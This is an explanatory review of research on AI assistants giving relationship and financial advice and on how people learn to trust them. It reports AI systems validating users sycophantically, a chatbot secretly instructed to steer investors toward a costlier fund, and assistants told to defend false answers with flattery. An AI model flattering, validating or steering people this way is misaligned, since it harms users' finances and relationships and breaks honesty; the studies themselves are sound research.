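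Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared sycophantic and neutral versions of an AI. In a test with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic version did not make them blame the other person more or take that person's perspective less. This suggests that some of the large gap in Cheng and colleagues' experiments came from the disapproving version. The two studies are still compatible, because someone can feel more justified without blaming the other person more.

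The live experiment also can't show whether anyone's judgement improved, because nobody had judged who was right in the participants' own conflicts. In the imagined conflicts, users of the Reddit forum had at least decided that the poster was wrong. The researchers assigned approval or disapproval at random, so some participants had presumably behaved well and still spent eight rounds with a model instructed to treat them as unjustified. Afterwards, the researchers told everyone that the AI's stance was not a real judgement of them.

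The main outcomes Cheng and colleagues measured were all feelings and intentions. The closest to an action was a message participants wrote to the other person. In it, 75% of people who had read the disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, against 50% of those who had read the supportive one. But the other person was imaginary, and apologising is easy when nobody will receive the apology. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a response published in *Science*, describes the experiments as establishing a causal link between the way developers align models and people's later behaviour. That goes too far, because Cheng and colleagues didn't observe whether anyone apologised to a real person or whether any relationship recovered or ended.

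An assistant's agreement can change a person's choice only if that person would otherwise have reconsidered. An average difference of half a point in willingness to repair the relationship doesn't show how many people were close to reconsidering.

### Three weeks with an agreeable assistant

A friend might correct one piece of bad advice from an assistant, but someone who consults an assistant every other day may come to see friends differently. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this in their largest study, which randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks, on subjects such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user's plan might be unwise, so that approval could do harm.

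All three versions used GPT-4o. For the neutral version, the researchers ran each reply through the model a second time to remove approving language, because GPT-4o tended to approve even when not instructed to.

Participants with the sycophantic AI rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral AI. The difference is small. About 58% of people in the neutral group would have been more satisfied than the average person in the sycophantic group, where 50% would mean no difference. People with the sycophantic AI didn't spend less time with other people or feel less understood by them, but they felt almost as understood by the AI. They felt only 0.13 points more understood by the humans in their lives than by the AI, compared with 0.56 points for people with the neutral AI.

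Ibrahim and colleagues argue that effortless understanding from an AI raises the standard by which people judge their friends. One of their shorter studies, with 592 people, fits this idea. After one conversation about a personal problem, people who had talked to the sycophantic AI expected that making a friend, partner or relative understand them would take slightly more effort. They were also more likely to feel they had talked about the problem enough. This could affect choices in a different way from the one Cheng and colleagues studied, since someone who feels they have talked enough may never hear a friend's objection.

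The evidence for the longer-term effect is still limited. The researchers planned satisfaction as an exploratory measure rather than a main test. They measured it in weekly surveys that the group without AI did not take, so the result doesn't show that using a sycophantic AI is worse than using none. The sycophantic and neutral groups did not differ in emotional well-being or intellectual humility, the willingness to accept that one might be wrong. Three weeks may be too short to see such changes, or there may be none.

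Letting users choose would not remove the problem. In another study, 500 people talked briefly to all three versions without knowing which was which, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, and they were no more likely than people who chose another version to cite the usefulness of its advice. Ibrahim and colleagues also cite an Anthropic analysis of real conversations, in which sycophancy was most common in relationship advice and some users pushed the model to validate them.

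### When support is the right advice

Disagreeing with the user would also be a poor default. Consider a woman who asks whether she is being too sensitive because her boyfriend reads her messages and controls her money. If the assistant tells her to see things from his side, it may help keep her in a dangerous relationship. She would score higher on Cheng and colleagues' repair scale if she decided to apologise and change herself, but that would be a worse result for her. An unnecessary apology does little harm in most quarrels but can do great harm with a controlling partner, so an assistant needs to ask about the situation before it encourages anyone to make up.

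Reassurance can also be accurate. Some people blame themselves for everything, and an assistant that finds them partly at fault in every account, just to seem balanced, would confirm that mistaken belief. Someone who has left a relationship after months of thought may need help getting through the week more than another argument for the other side.

Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people what they would want when discussing a personal problem. Participants considered understanding and encouragement much more important from someone close to them than from an AI, but they wanted practical advice and new perspectives about equally from both. In a separate study of 391 people, a sycophantic AI provided more comfort than a neutral one, but participants did not rate it as significantly more informative. That comfort may still be valuable to someone who has nobody to call.

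An assistant can comfort someone without endorsing what they did. It can take the man's hurt seriously and still ask what happened before his girlfriend snapped. In support of this, Cheng and colleagues found that a disapproving reply worked about as well in a friendly tone as in a neutral one. Developers may find it harder than experimenters did to separate warmth from endorsement. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher had earlier found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

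Some users already get both support and criticism. Kim and colleagues interviewed seven heavy users, including a 39-year-old doctoral student who had told ChatGPT about a past conflict with his academic adviser. It supported some of his complaints but also pointed out that his confrontational reply had gone against the conservative norms of Korean academic life. He had not expected it to do both. Criticism doesn't always drive users away: a woman in *From Reliance to Overreliance* kept asking a companion chatbot for advice about her boyfriend even though it sometimes answered harshly.

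In interviews for *From Content to Strategy* (2026), about half of the participants said that AI really helped them manage relationships, and some said it had shown them the other person's point of view during a conflict. One man said he wouldn't be dating his girlfriend without it. Another participant thought it had made her less harsh, even if the relationship hadn't changed much, and a third said only that it hadn't made things worse. Some used it less over time because they felt they had learned to communicate without it. These are the users' own accounts, and the other people in these relationships might describe the effects differently.

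## Credit, saving and investing: how the question and the provider shape the advice

Suppose someone owes $5,000 on a credit card at 24% a year and asks an assistant whether to pay it off with a five-year loan at 14%. The right answer depends on how much they can pay each month, which they didn't mention. A reply that recommends the loan would sound prudent anyway, because the loan's rate and monthly payment are much lower.

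For a debt P, a monthly interest rate i and n equal payments, the standard formula is:

monthly payment = P × i / (1 − (1 + i)^−n)

| | Monthly payment | Time to clear the debt | Total interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card at 24%, cleared quickly | $389 | 15 months | $840 |
| Loan at 14%, as scheduled | $116 | 60 months | $1,980 |
| Loan at 14%, repaid early | $389 | 14 months | $450 |
| Card at 24%, low payments | $116 | 99 months | $6,530 |

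Someone who can afford $389 a month would pay $1,140 more in interest by taking the five-year loan and following its schedule than by clearing the card in 15 months, because they would be in debt four times as long. They would do best to take the loan and keep paying $389 a month, if the lender allows early repayment without a charge. Someone who can spare only $116 a month would save about $4,550 with the loan, and advice to avoid long loans and clear the card within 15 months would be useless to them.

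These figures leave out fees and assume that the person doesn't run up a new balance on the card. An assistant can't work out the fees or the chance of new debt from a balance and an interest rate, so it has to ask about them, just as it has to ask about symptoms that a patient didn't think to mention.

### The nearest evidence on borrowing

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a chatbot's advice changes what people actually borrow or repay, so the evidence on credit is indirect. The closest study, *Robo-Advice for Borrower Repayment Decisions* (Chak, Croxson and colleagues, 2022), tested an automated calculator. The researchers gave 3,423 UK adults a series of made-up repayment problems on behalf of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator.

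In one problem, people had £1,000 to divide among three loans with rates of 22.5%, 45.9% and 49.5%. The best plan is to clear the most expensive loan first and put what is left towards the next. It leaves £28.81 of interest to pay that month, while the worst plan leaves £45.57. The researchers scored each answer by how much of the possible saving the person missed:

savings forgone = (interest paid − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

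Without advice, people missed an average of 21.9% of the possible savings, or about £3.70 a month in this example. Offering free automated advice reduced the missed share by 14.6 percentage points. The reduction was 19.6 points when people accepted the advice, which they did in about three-quarters of the problems. People with low financial literacy gained the most from using it. Explaining the reasoning behind the advice lowered take-up from 80% to 70%.

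This is a large effect on choices, measured against a control group. But the calculator's task was much easier than a chatbot's. The calculator was always right, and the researchers told people so. The problem stated every balance and rate and the sum available, and everyone had the same goal of paying as little as possible. Someone asking a chatbot about a card and a loan has to supply those facts, and may care more about getting through the month than about total interest.

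Habit Weekly's *AI's Role in Our Financial Choices* describes an Australian experiment in which 1,200 people could pick a credit card themselves or have their bank's AI pick one. More than 48% were willing to leave the choice to the AI, but this figure doesn't show whether they would have ended up with a better card.

### Following AI advice for a lifetime, in a simulation

There is more evidence on saving and investing. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) uses simulations to estimate what would happen to people who followed an assistant's advice throughout their adult lives.

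Researchers first asked roughly 1,000 American adults to write three messages to an AI adviser. One described their finances, one asked how much to spend over the next year, and one asked how to invest their savings. The descriptions averaged 43 words, and only 34% included a dollar amount.

The researchers then simulated 1,000 people from age 22 to 89. For each year of a simulated life, they took messages from a respondent of similar age, income and employment, and replaced the respondent's figures with the simulated person's. GPT-5.2 replied, and a second model turned the reply into amounts to spend, save and invest. The simulation then drew that year's wages, job changes and market returns at random.

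One respondent was 23, earned $30,000 and wanted "preferably slow gain". GPT-5.2 suggested an emergency fund, a cheap index fund and saving 15% to 30% of income, but investing less if rent was high. The second model took the midpoint, 22.5%, which came to $6,633 for a simulated person with an income of $29,480. The advice about rent didn't affect this figure, because the respondent hadn't mentioned rent and the simulation doesn't include it.

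As their main benchmark, the researchers used the life-cycle model, economists' standard account of how to spread spending over a lifetime. An extra $1,000 is worth more to someone in a lean year than in a good one, so people do better if they save while they earn and draw on those savings when they lose a job or retire. In simplified form, the model chooses spending and investments to maximise the average, over all possible futures, of:

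sum over years t of β^t × C_t^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

Here C_t is spending in year t, β measures patience, and γ measures dislike of risk. With β below 1, a person cares somewhat less about next year than about this one.

By this benchmark, the advice was broadly good. A third of the survey respondents owned no shares, and more than a fifth in every age group had less than $10,000. Over 99% of people who followed GPT-5.2's advice would own shares at some point, mostly through diversified funds, and nearly all would have substantial savings by age 30. Gemini 3 Flash gave similar results.

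The advice was too cautious about spending. The life-cycle model reproduces it only with a β of 1.044, as if people cared 4.4% more about next year than about this one. GPT-5.2 mentioned emergency funds and other ready cash in 83% of its replies, though only 6% of respondents had raised the subject. Yet when simulated people following its advice lost their jobs and about half their income, they also cut their spending by about half, even though they had saved money for this purpose.

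Some of this came from the questions people asked. The researchers also wrote a longer message that gave all the person's figures, stated what returns to expect and told the model to act as a professional adviser. With that message, spending fell less after a job loss and recovered sooner, and the implied β dropped to 0.99. GPT-5.2 could evidently give better advice on spending than it gave in response to most people's messages. But with either kind of message, the simulated portfolios drifted with the market, probably because the replies mostly covered where to put new savings and not whether to move existing ones.

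The comparison with respondents' current finances makes the advice look somewhat better than it is, because the simulated people followed it every year from age 22 and the simulation leaves out children and medical bills. It also doesn't allow borrowing. GPT-5.2 told the 23-year-old to pay off credit cards before investing, but no simulated person could have a card balance, so the study can't show whether the model's advice on debt is good.

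### What a poor question costs

To see how much the question's wording mattered, Choukhmane and colleagues reran the simulation with messages from one group of respondents at a time, keeping wages and market returns the same.

| Whose messages the simulation used | Difference in average wealth at 60 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Low rather than high financial literacy | −$45,878 (about −4.1%) | Smaller share in risky investments |
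| No experience of AI financial advice rather than some | −$99,797 (about −5.7%) | Lower saving |
| Women rather than men | −$59,890 (about −4.1%) | Smaller share in risky investments |

People with low financial literacy gave less information about their situation and got less personalized advice, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, where de Silva works. The gap in dollars is imprecise, with a rough 95% interval from $97,000 less to $6,000 more, though the percentage gap is clearer. The dollar gap for people new to AI advice is better established, at between $44,000 and $156,000.

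Less wealth at 60 doesn't necessarily mean a worse life. Shares earn more on average but can fall sharply, and someone who would sell in a panic may be better off with fewer of them. The gap linked to AI experience is even harder to interpret, because the savings rates in GPT-5.2's advice were too high by the researchers' benchmark. People advised to save a little less may therefore have been no worse off.

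The simulation also assumes that people follow the advice completely. In the experiments that Bailey and colleagues combined, people moved on average 39% of the way towards an adviser's figure. At that rate, someone who saves 5% of their income and is advised to save 22.5% would save about 12%, and they would have to keep doing so for 40 years to get the benefit. Choukhmane and colleagues leave open whether and how people would act on the advice.

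### Biases in the advice itself

Men's messages mentioned stocks more often, and women's mentioned debt and savings deposits more often. To separate the effect of the message from that of the writer's sex, Choukhmane and colleagues took the 83% of messages that didn't mention gender and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. Women's messages led to a share in risky investments 0.92 percentage points lower than men's, whichever label was added. Adding "I am a woman" instead of "I am a man" to the same message lowered the share by a further 0.54 points.

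On savings of $100,000, the label would move $540 out of risky investments. The model may be repeating a stereotype, or it may be making a reasonable guess, since women hold fewer shares on average. Instead of guessing, it could ask how the person would feel about losing a fifth of their savings in a year.

*Biased echoes*, an older study by Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann, was much more critical of AI investment advice. The researchers had ChatGPT 3.5 and early versions of Copilot and Gemini advise imaginary investors with $10,000. Compared with a global stock fund, the recommended portfolios put more money into American companies and a few industries. They also followed recent trends more, relied more on managers who try to beat the market, and cost more in fees. Instructions meant to correct these biases only partly worked.

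The models have improved since then, but that may not fully explain the difference between the studies. Winder and colleagues asked for a table with the name and ticker symbol of each investment, which invites a list of well-known companies. Respondents in Choukhmane and colleagues' study asked more general questions. That study's simulation also treats all diversified share funds as one kind of investment, so it would miss a tilt towards the United States or a fund that charges ten times as much as its rival. AI advice doesn't always reinforce people's mistakes. It reduced some decision biases in *How can LLMs reduce our own biases* (2025), an experiment by the Behavioural Insights Team.

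### A chatbot told which product to promote

Steering is likely to involve fees, because the fees customers pay are the seller's income. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) tested how far a chatbot could push people towards the more expensive of two otherwise identical funds.

Each participant had 100 units of play money in each of six periods and decided how much, x, to invest every time. They then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index. Provider A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value. Provider B charged 6 units per purchase and 3% of the final value. In both cases:

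final value = (x − purchase fee) × (1 − final fee) × market growth

Someone investing 45 units has 43 × 0.91 = 39.1 left before growth with provider A, and 39 × 0.97 = 37.8 with provider B. Someone investing 100 has 89.2 left with A and 91.2 with B. A is better up to 66 units, and B is better from 67. Market growth multiplies both results equally, so which provider is better doesn't depend on the market or on how the person feels about risk.

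Three hundred investors chose without advice. Another 600 talked to a chatbot built on GPT-5 mini, which the researchers had secretly told to promote either A or B, chosen at random. A third group of 600 talked to the same chatbot but were told it belonged to their bank. A further 600 each consulted another participant, who earned £2.50 if the investor chose a particular provider. The last 200 consulted people who said they worked as financial advisers and who were paid on the same terms.

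| Share who chose the better provider | Adviser promoted the better one | Adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Lay human adviser | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without advice, 63.7% of participants chose the better provider. When the neutral chatbot promoted the worse one, that share fell by 29.3 percentage points, so the chatbot must have changed the decisions of at least 46% of the people who would otherwise have chosen well. The model was able to identify the better provider, and picked it 99% of the time in a separate check with no instruction to promote anyone.

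Maier and colleagues' donation experiment found no such effect, but in that study ChatGPT mostly went along with people's own plans. The Bayreuth chatbot was steering people toward a particular choice, and many of the investors probably had no firm view about two unfamiliar fee schedules.

The chatbot was clearly more persuasive than lay advisers. Its advantage over professionals was smaller, and also less certain because that group had only 200 investors. However, *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), a field experiment with a large European savings bank, found that customers were more likely to follow investment advice when a banker had the final say over it than when it came from AI alone.

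### Knowing that the adviser has an interest

Greubel and colleagues expected people to be more wary of the bank's chatbot. They told investors who used it that another participant was playing the bank and would earn a bonus that depended on the investor's choice. This disclosure made no clear difference. When the chatbot promoted the worse provider, 35.2% of investors chose well with the bank's chatbot and 34.4% with the neutral one. The rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 7 percentage points lower with the bank's chatbot to 9 points higher, so a modest protective effect is still possible.

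The investors didn't know which provider earned the bank its bonus. Someone who learns only that an adviser has an interest can't tell which choice the advice favours, and in half the cases it favoured the better one. A notice such as "we earn more if you choose this fund" might work better, though there is some evidence against this. Greubel and colleagues cite an experiment by Salvi and colleagues (2026) in which chatbots led people to choose sponsored products more often, and disclosing the sponsorship did not significantly reduce the effect.

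Being able to choose well alone didn't protect people either. Among investors for whom B was better, 87.7% chose it without advice, but only about 48% did when either chatbot promoted A. Some investors who chose B without advice may have been right by luck, since B also had the lower percentage fee, which people often look at first. Investors who choose that way would have no solid reason to resist a chatbot that pointed to A's lower purchase fee.

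Investors who received harmful advice barely noticed. They rated their satisfaction with the neutral chatbot at 3.75 out of 5 when it promoted the worse provider, compared with 4.08 when it promoted the better one. A bank monitoring customer ratings would see a slight dip.

The stakes in the experiment were tiny. Under the published payment formula, choosing the worse provider cost someone who invested the full amount about 6 pence on average. Participants had little reason to check the figures, and they might check more carefully before committing their pension. But the same mistake would cost about $2,200 on a $100,000 investment, and real fees are often harder to compare.

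The experiment shows what a seller could do with a chatbot, but it isn't evidence that any seller does this. It also had no group with an ordinary assistant that was trying to help, so the 23.6-point gain from the neutral chatbot's good advice came from a chatbot that had been told to promote an option that happened to be the better one.

### Credit offers inside ChatGPT

Lenders can now reach people while they are asking AI for advice. Experian, a company that keeps records of people's borrowing, launched a personal loan app inside ChatGPT in June (Experian, 2026). In August, it added a credit card app that compares annual fees, rewards and interest rates (Experian, 2026). Both apps show products from Experian's partners, then send people to Experian's website for offers matched to their credit records.

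Synchrony, an American lender, also plans to bring promotional financing into ChatGPT, according to PYMNTS's *AI Opens a New Distribution Channel for Credit*. PPC Land's *ChatGPT users in the UK gain their 1250 Experian credit score* (2026) reports that Snapchat lets a company's own chatbot talk to users in a sponsored chat, with credit and personal finance as the first use and Experian as the first test partner.

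PYMNTS gives the example of someone who asks an AI how to reduce their monthly expenses and sees loan options in the same conversation. This could be the person with the $5,000 card balance. A loan at $116 a month would reduce their monthly expenses, as they asked, but if they could have managed $389 a month, the loan would cost them $1,140 more overall.

Experian doesn't say in either announcement who pays for the service. Comparison sites commonly earn a commission when a customer takes out a product, and Experian may too, but neither announcement mentions commissions or says whether payments affect the order of the offers or whether OpenAI receives a share. Experian does disclose that the products come from its partner network, that terms vary, and that applying may affect a person's credit score. It describes the loan app as a way to "explore personal loan offers", but the small print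 says the ChatGPT version "does not provide loan offers or make credit decisions".

Nothing suggests that Experian has told its apps to promote worse products, as the Bayreuth researchers did with their chatbot. But a limited selection of loans can steer people without false or pushy advice. Suppose the best five-year loan from a partner charges 14% interest, while a credit union outside the network would lend at 11%. Borrowing $5,000 through the app would cost about $460 more in interest, even if the app compared its partners' loans perfectly. A person who sees a neat table of offers during a helpful conversation may not think to look elsewhere.

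The apps could also help someone who would otherwise take the first loan their bank offers to find a cheaper one in the table. Rates from lenders are more reliable than rates a language model generates from its training data. Experian and its partners could measure whether people borrow more, or at better rates, after using the apps, since they can see who applies.

### What regulators require

Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, says in *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* that it does not regulate general-purpose chatbots, but that a tool set up specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within its remit. Someone who loses money by following ChatGPT's advice therefore cannot claim the compensation available to customers of regulated advisers.

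In July 2026, the FCA surveyed 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them. Of these, 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated, and 32% expected compensation if the advice went wrong. Most (73%) knew that AI can be inaccurate, so their mistake was more about who would pay for a bad result than about how good the advice is.

What counts as regulated advice may change. Sheldon Mills, an executive director of the FCA, led a review published the same month. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that he thinks personal recommendations from a chatbot could start to look like regulated advice. He recommended that the FCA consider within three to six months whether to change what its rules cover. ITPro's *FCA recommends expanded powers to boost financial services AI regulation* reports that, in the FCA's survey for the review, one in five adults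 was open to letting general-purpose AI make financial decisions for them, including on debt. Some critics think the existing rules may already apply. Gareth Fatchett argues in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* that the regulator's claim that chatbot users are not receiving regulated advice "deserves serious scrutiny".

According to Greubel and colleagues, European and American rules on investment advice require more than disclosure. Under EU law, a firm whose chatbot uses a customer's circumstances to recommend a particular fund generally has to act in that customer's best interests. But recommending only a provider, as the Bayreuth chatbot did, may not count as investment advice. The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people that they are talking to an AI, but not to say whose interests the AI serves. In the United States, brokers can't meet their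 duty to retail customers through disclosure alone, and the Securities and Exchange Commission has said that recommending the more expensive of two otherwise equal products would breach that duty. These investment rules don't cover credit cards or personal loans.

Greubel and colleagues propose that firms screen their chatbots' recommendations for products that are worse than an available alternative in every possible outcome, and document a reason whenever they recommend one anyway. A similar check on loans would flag the 14% loan if the 11% loan had the same terms and the firm had to include loans from outside its own network. The check wouldn't show whether to take a five-year loan or clear the card in 15 months, because that depends on what the person can pay each month.

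## What people learn about an assistant from repeated use

To learn from experience when to trust an assistant, people need results that arrive soon, show clearly whether the advice was good, and can be traced to the advice. If people did learn this, misplaced trust would mostly affect new users, and single-session trials would exaggerate it.

The outcome of advice about a headache is usually known within days, but it can mislead. Suppose an assistant wrongly tells everyone with a sudden, severe headache to rest, and one such headache in 20 is dangerous. Someone who follows this advice three times has an 86% chance of recovering all three times, and may well conclude that the assistant is good at judging headaches. Sound advice can also look bad, as when someone is told to go to an emergency department, waits for hours and has a scan that finds nothing.

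Someone with card debt who takes the five-year loan sees their monthly payment fall from $389 to $116 immediately, while the extra $1,140 of interest builds up over the next five years. They could, however, have checked the advice beforehand with a loan calculator.

After a quarrel, a partner may reply within minutes to a message the assistant worded. But an angry reply could be a reaction to the wording, the quarrel itself or a bad day at work.

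### Advisers that were always, sometimes or never right

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how much people learn when they get clear results immediately and when they get none. Participants in four experiments answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. One question was whether a billiard ball is rougher than the Earth would be at the same size.

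Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually an AI model, and answered them again. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer, so the researchers could see how its record affected its influence. They told the model which answer to defend and allowed it to lie. Participants who got feedback saw the correct answer after each conversation.

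The table shows how many people adopted the adviser's answer to the fifth question.

| Adviser and feedback | Always right before | Half right before | Never right before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: AI, feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2: AI, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3: AI, feedback | 67% | – | 21% |
| Experiment 3: AI, no feedback | 38% | – | 48% |
| Experiment 3: bare hint, feedback | 25% | – | 6% |
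| Experiment 3: bare hint, no feedback | 19% | – | 16% |
| Experiment 4: AI, feedback | 90% | 55% | – |
| Experiment 4: human, feedback | 51% | 45% | – |

The first two experiments, with 123 and 128 students, ended with a question that the participant was unsure about. With feedback, the assistant's record affected whether participants adopted its answer, yet 61% still did so after it had been wrong four times in a row. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched answers by chance in the first experiment. Participants who saw the four wrong answers rated the assistant's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, so many of them followed an assistant they didn't trust. Without feedback, its record had no effect.

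The third experiment was a harder test. On the final question, the assistant always argued against an answer that the 420 students had got right and were about 95% confident in. With feedback, 67% gave up their correct answer if the assistant had been right until then, compared with 21% if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, 38% gave it up if the assistant had always been right and 48% if it had always been wrong. This difference could easily be due to chance. By a rough calculation, the bad record could have made the assistant anywhere from 10 percentage points less persuasive to 30 points more. There is much stronger evidence that feedback changes how much the assistant's record affects its persuasiveness.

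The 67% figure also shows the limits of learning. Those participants had correctly learned from feedback on earlier answers that the assistant was reliable, but they had not learned to recognise when it was wrong, and they followed its incorrect advice.

The bare hints, which named an answer without giving a reason, persuaded far fewer people than conversations did. But when people received feedback, the hints' past accuracy mattered too. Jones and colleagues think people may simply learn how often an adviser is right, as they would with any signal, without the conversation building special trust.

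### Trust that starts high

Trust in the assistant was high from the start, although Jones and colleagues had expected people to begin warily and trust it more as it proved reliable. In the fourth experiment, with American adults recruited online, 83% of those who disagreed with the assistant adopted its answer in the first conversation. After four conversations, the share had risen only to 90% among people whose assistant had been right every time, and had fallen to 55% among those whose assistant had been right half the time.

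The comparison with 83% slightly understates the effect of a good record, because most of the answers the AI defended in those first conversations were true, and true answers are easier to defend. In a comparison they hadn't planned, the researchers looked at conversations in which the AI was equally likely to be right, and found that a good record raised its success from 74% to 90%.

Human advisers were less persuasive than the AI, and a good record didn't clearly help them. But they were other participants, not experts, and they had to defend answers chosen at random. When defending a correct answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. One told a participant that helium makes a balloon defy gravity. An adviser who gives a bad reason for a correct answer may deserve little credit, so this result shouldn't be applied to doctors or financial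 planners.

Participants had some ability to spot bad arguments. In the third experiment's opening conversations, which gave no feedback, people who disagreed with the assistant adopted its answer 81% of the time when it was true and 48% when it was false. Yet those who had resisted several false answers were no harder to persuade at the end. Perhaps they were confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. The absurd advice in Landes and colleagues' experiment likewise lowered a chatbot's ratings but had no clear effect on its later influence.

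Participants also struggled to tell why an assistant was wrong. Even with feedback, they thought honest error and deliberate deception were about equally likely, although the researchers had instructed the assistant to mislead them. Someone whose bank's chatbot keeps recommending expensive funds might likewise attribute the recommendations to poor software.

### Flattery and effortful thinking

Jones and colleagues also looked for features of the conversations that were associated with successful persuasion. When participants initially disagreed with the AI, the odds of persuading them were 1.55 times as high if it used flattery. For an assistant that persuaded 70% of people without flattery, this would mean persuading 78% with it. The association was stronger when the researchers counted only flattery in the assistant's opening message.

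The researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so the model may have flattered people who already sounded open to persuasion. Flattery also can't be essential to persuasion, because GPT-5, the model in the fourth experiment, was still very persuasive despite using less of it. On comparable questions, GPT-5 flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for the older GPT-4.5.

People who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, were somewhat harder to persuade. Someone one standard deviation above average on this trait was about 4 percentage points less likely to adopt the assistant's answer, a small difference compared with the 46-point gap between good and bad records when students got feedback. Participants who said they knew more about physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly but were no better at resisting the assistant.

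The experiments used reasoning puzzles, and participants earned no more for getting them right. Someone deciding whether to go to hospital or stay in bed has more reason to think hard. The assistants were also unusual because they were instructed to defend false answers, whereas an ordinary assistant normally gives the answer its training makes most likely. The experiments show that people can fail to notice when an assistant has a terrible record, but they don't measure how common such assistants are in real use.

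### Agreement as a substitute for results

People who never learn the right answer can still compare an adviser's answers with their own. On two-choice questions, if the person is right with probability a, the adviser is right with probability b, and their mistakes are independent:

agreement rate = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

Someone who is right 70% of the time will agree with a 90% accurate adviser on 66% of questions and with a 60% accurate adviser on 54%. Agreement is therefore a clue to accuracy. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, propose that people improve on this clue by giving more weight to agreement on questions they feel sure about. In one experiment, 46 people judged which of two boxes held more dots and heard from four advisers of differing quality. Participants could tell the advisers apart even without feedback.

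The method fails for someone who is only guessing, because if a is 0.5, every adviser agrees with them half the time, however accurate it is. Jones and colleagues' participants were close to this position, since they were right on half of the opening questions and the assistant agreed with them on exactly half. Their experiments may therefore make learning without feedback look harder than it is for people who know something about the subject. Someone asking about an unfamiliar symptom, though, may know very little.

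The method also fails when the adviser shares the person's mistakes or adapts to their opinions. A perfect adviser would agree with the person in the example only 70% of the time. An assistant that went along with them 87% of the time, as ChatGPT did with people's donation plans in Maier and colleagues' experiment, would seem better than a perfect adviser. Repeated use can therefore build trust in a sycophantic assistant without giving the person any evidence that its advice is good.

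### Trust that carries over from other tasks

Some uses of AI give quick, clear results. A programmer finds out within seconds whether a program runs. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) reports that students' trust in a coding assistant more often rose after their first use and fell after extended use.

Many people use one assistant for both code and personal decisions, so what they learn from one task may affect how far they trust it on another. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use a simulated AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. The AI's accuracy differed between tasks, and people learned whether each of its ten answers per task was right. People who thought the AI was 10 points more accurate than others did at the end of one task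 expected it to be 3 to 4 points more accurate at the start of the next.

People also changed their beliefs slowly. The researchers compared them with an ideal learner who treats an initial belief as if it came from a number of earlier answers:

new estimate = (S × first estimate + right answers) / (S + right answers + wrong answers)

S is the number of observed answers that would carry as much weight as a person's initial belief. Suppose someone expects an assistant to be 80% accurate, with S equal to 10, and then sees it give two right answers and three wrong ones. The ideal learner's estimate falls to 67%. On average, people moved about half as far, which here would leave their estimate at roughly 73%.

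That average combines two kinds of response. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalyzed the same data and found that 67% of the time, people did not change their stated belief after feedback. When they did change it, they moved it nearly as far as the ideal learner did. Someone whose answer stayed the same may still have learned something but rounded their answer or moved the slider as little as possible.

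Better models can lead to worse decisions when people extend their trust from one task to another. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 examples of how people predict where else a model will succeed after seeing it get something right or wrong. When the stakes were high, more capable models could do worse on the questions people chose to give them, because they failed on questions people expected them to get right. Someone whose assistant writes flawless emails may therefore trust it too much on medication doses.

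### Five days of relationship advice

The Google DeepMind trial by Akbulut and colleagues shows that people's views of an assistant can change even when they discuss relationship problems, which, unlike puzzles, mostly lack right answers. Its 992 participants talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The topics included setting boundaries with someone draining and preparing for a difficult conversation.

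The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three versions of the assistant. One kept no information between sessions, another used summaries of the person's earlier conversations, and the third used a profile drawn from a long questionnaire about the person's life, personality and values.

In all three groups, people rated the chatbot as more competent over the five days. Their ratings rose by an average of 0.14 points per session on an 11-point scale, or a little over half a point in total. Agreement with the statement "I would act on the advice" rose by 0.08 points per session on a 7-point scale, or about 0.3 points in total, and rose somewhat faster in the questionnaire group. Personalisation didn't make the chatbot seem more competent or closer to the user.

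Nobody had told these people whether the advice was good, so they may have grown more confident through familiarity alone. They may also have tried some of the advice and liked the result. Another possible explanation is the change in topics. The researchers' list began with a "blueprint" for an ideal relationship and ended with a specific conversation that the person needed to have. If everyone followed that order, the later advice may just have been easier to act on. The analysis also left out the people who dropped out, about 10% of those who started, and some of them may have found the chatbot useless.

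In a three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, participants felt increasingly understood over 12 sessions, even though the chatbot kept no memory of earlier sessions. No other reaction to the conversations grew over time, including ratings of helpfulness and intentions to act on the advice.

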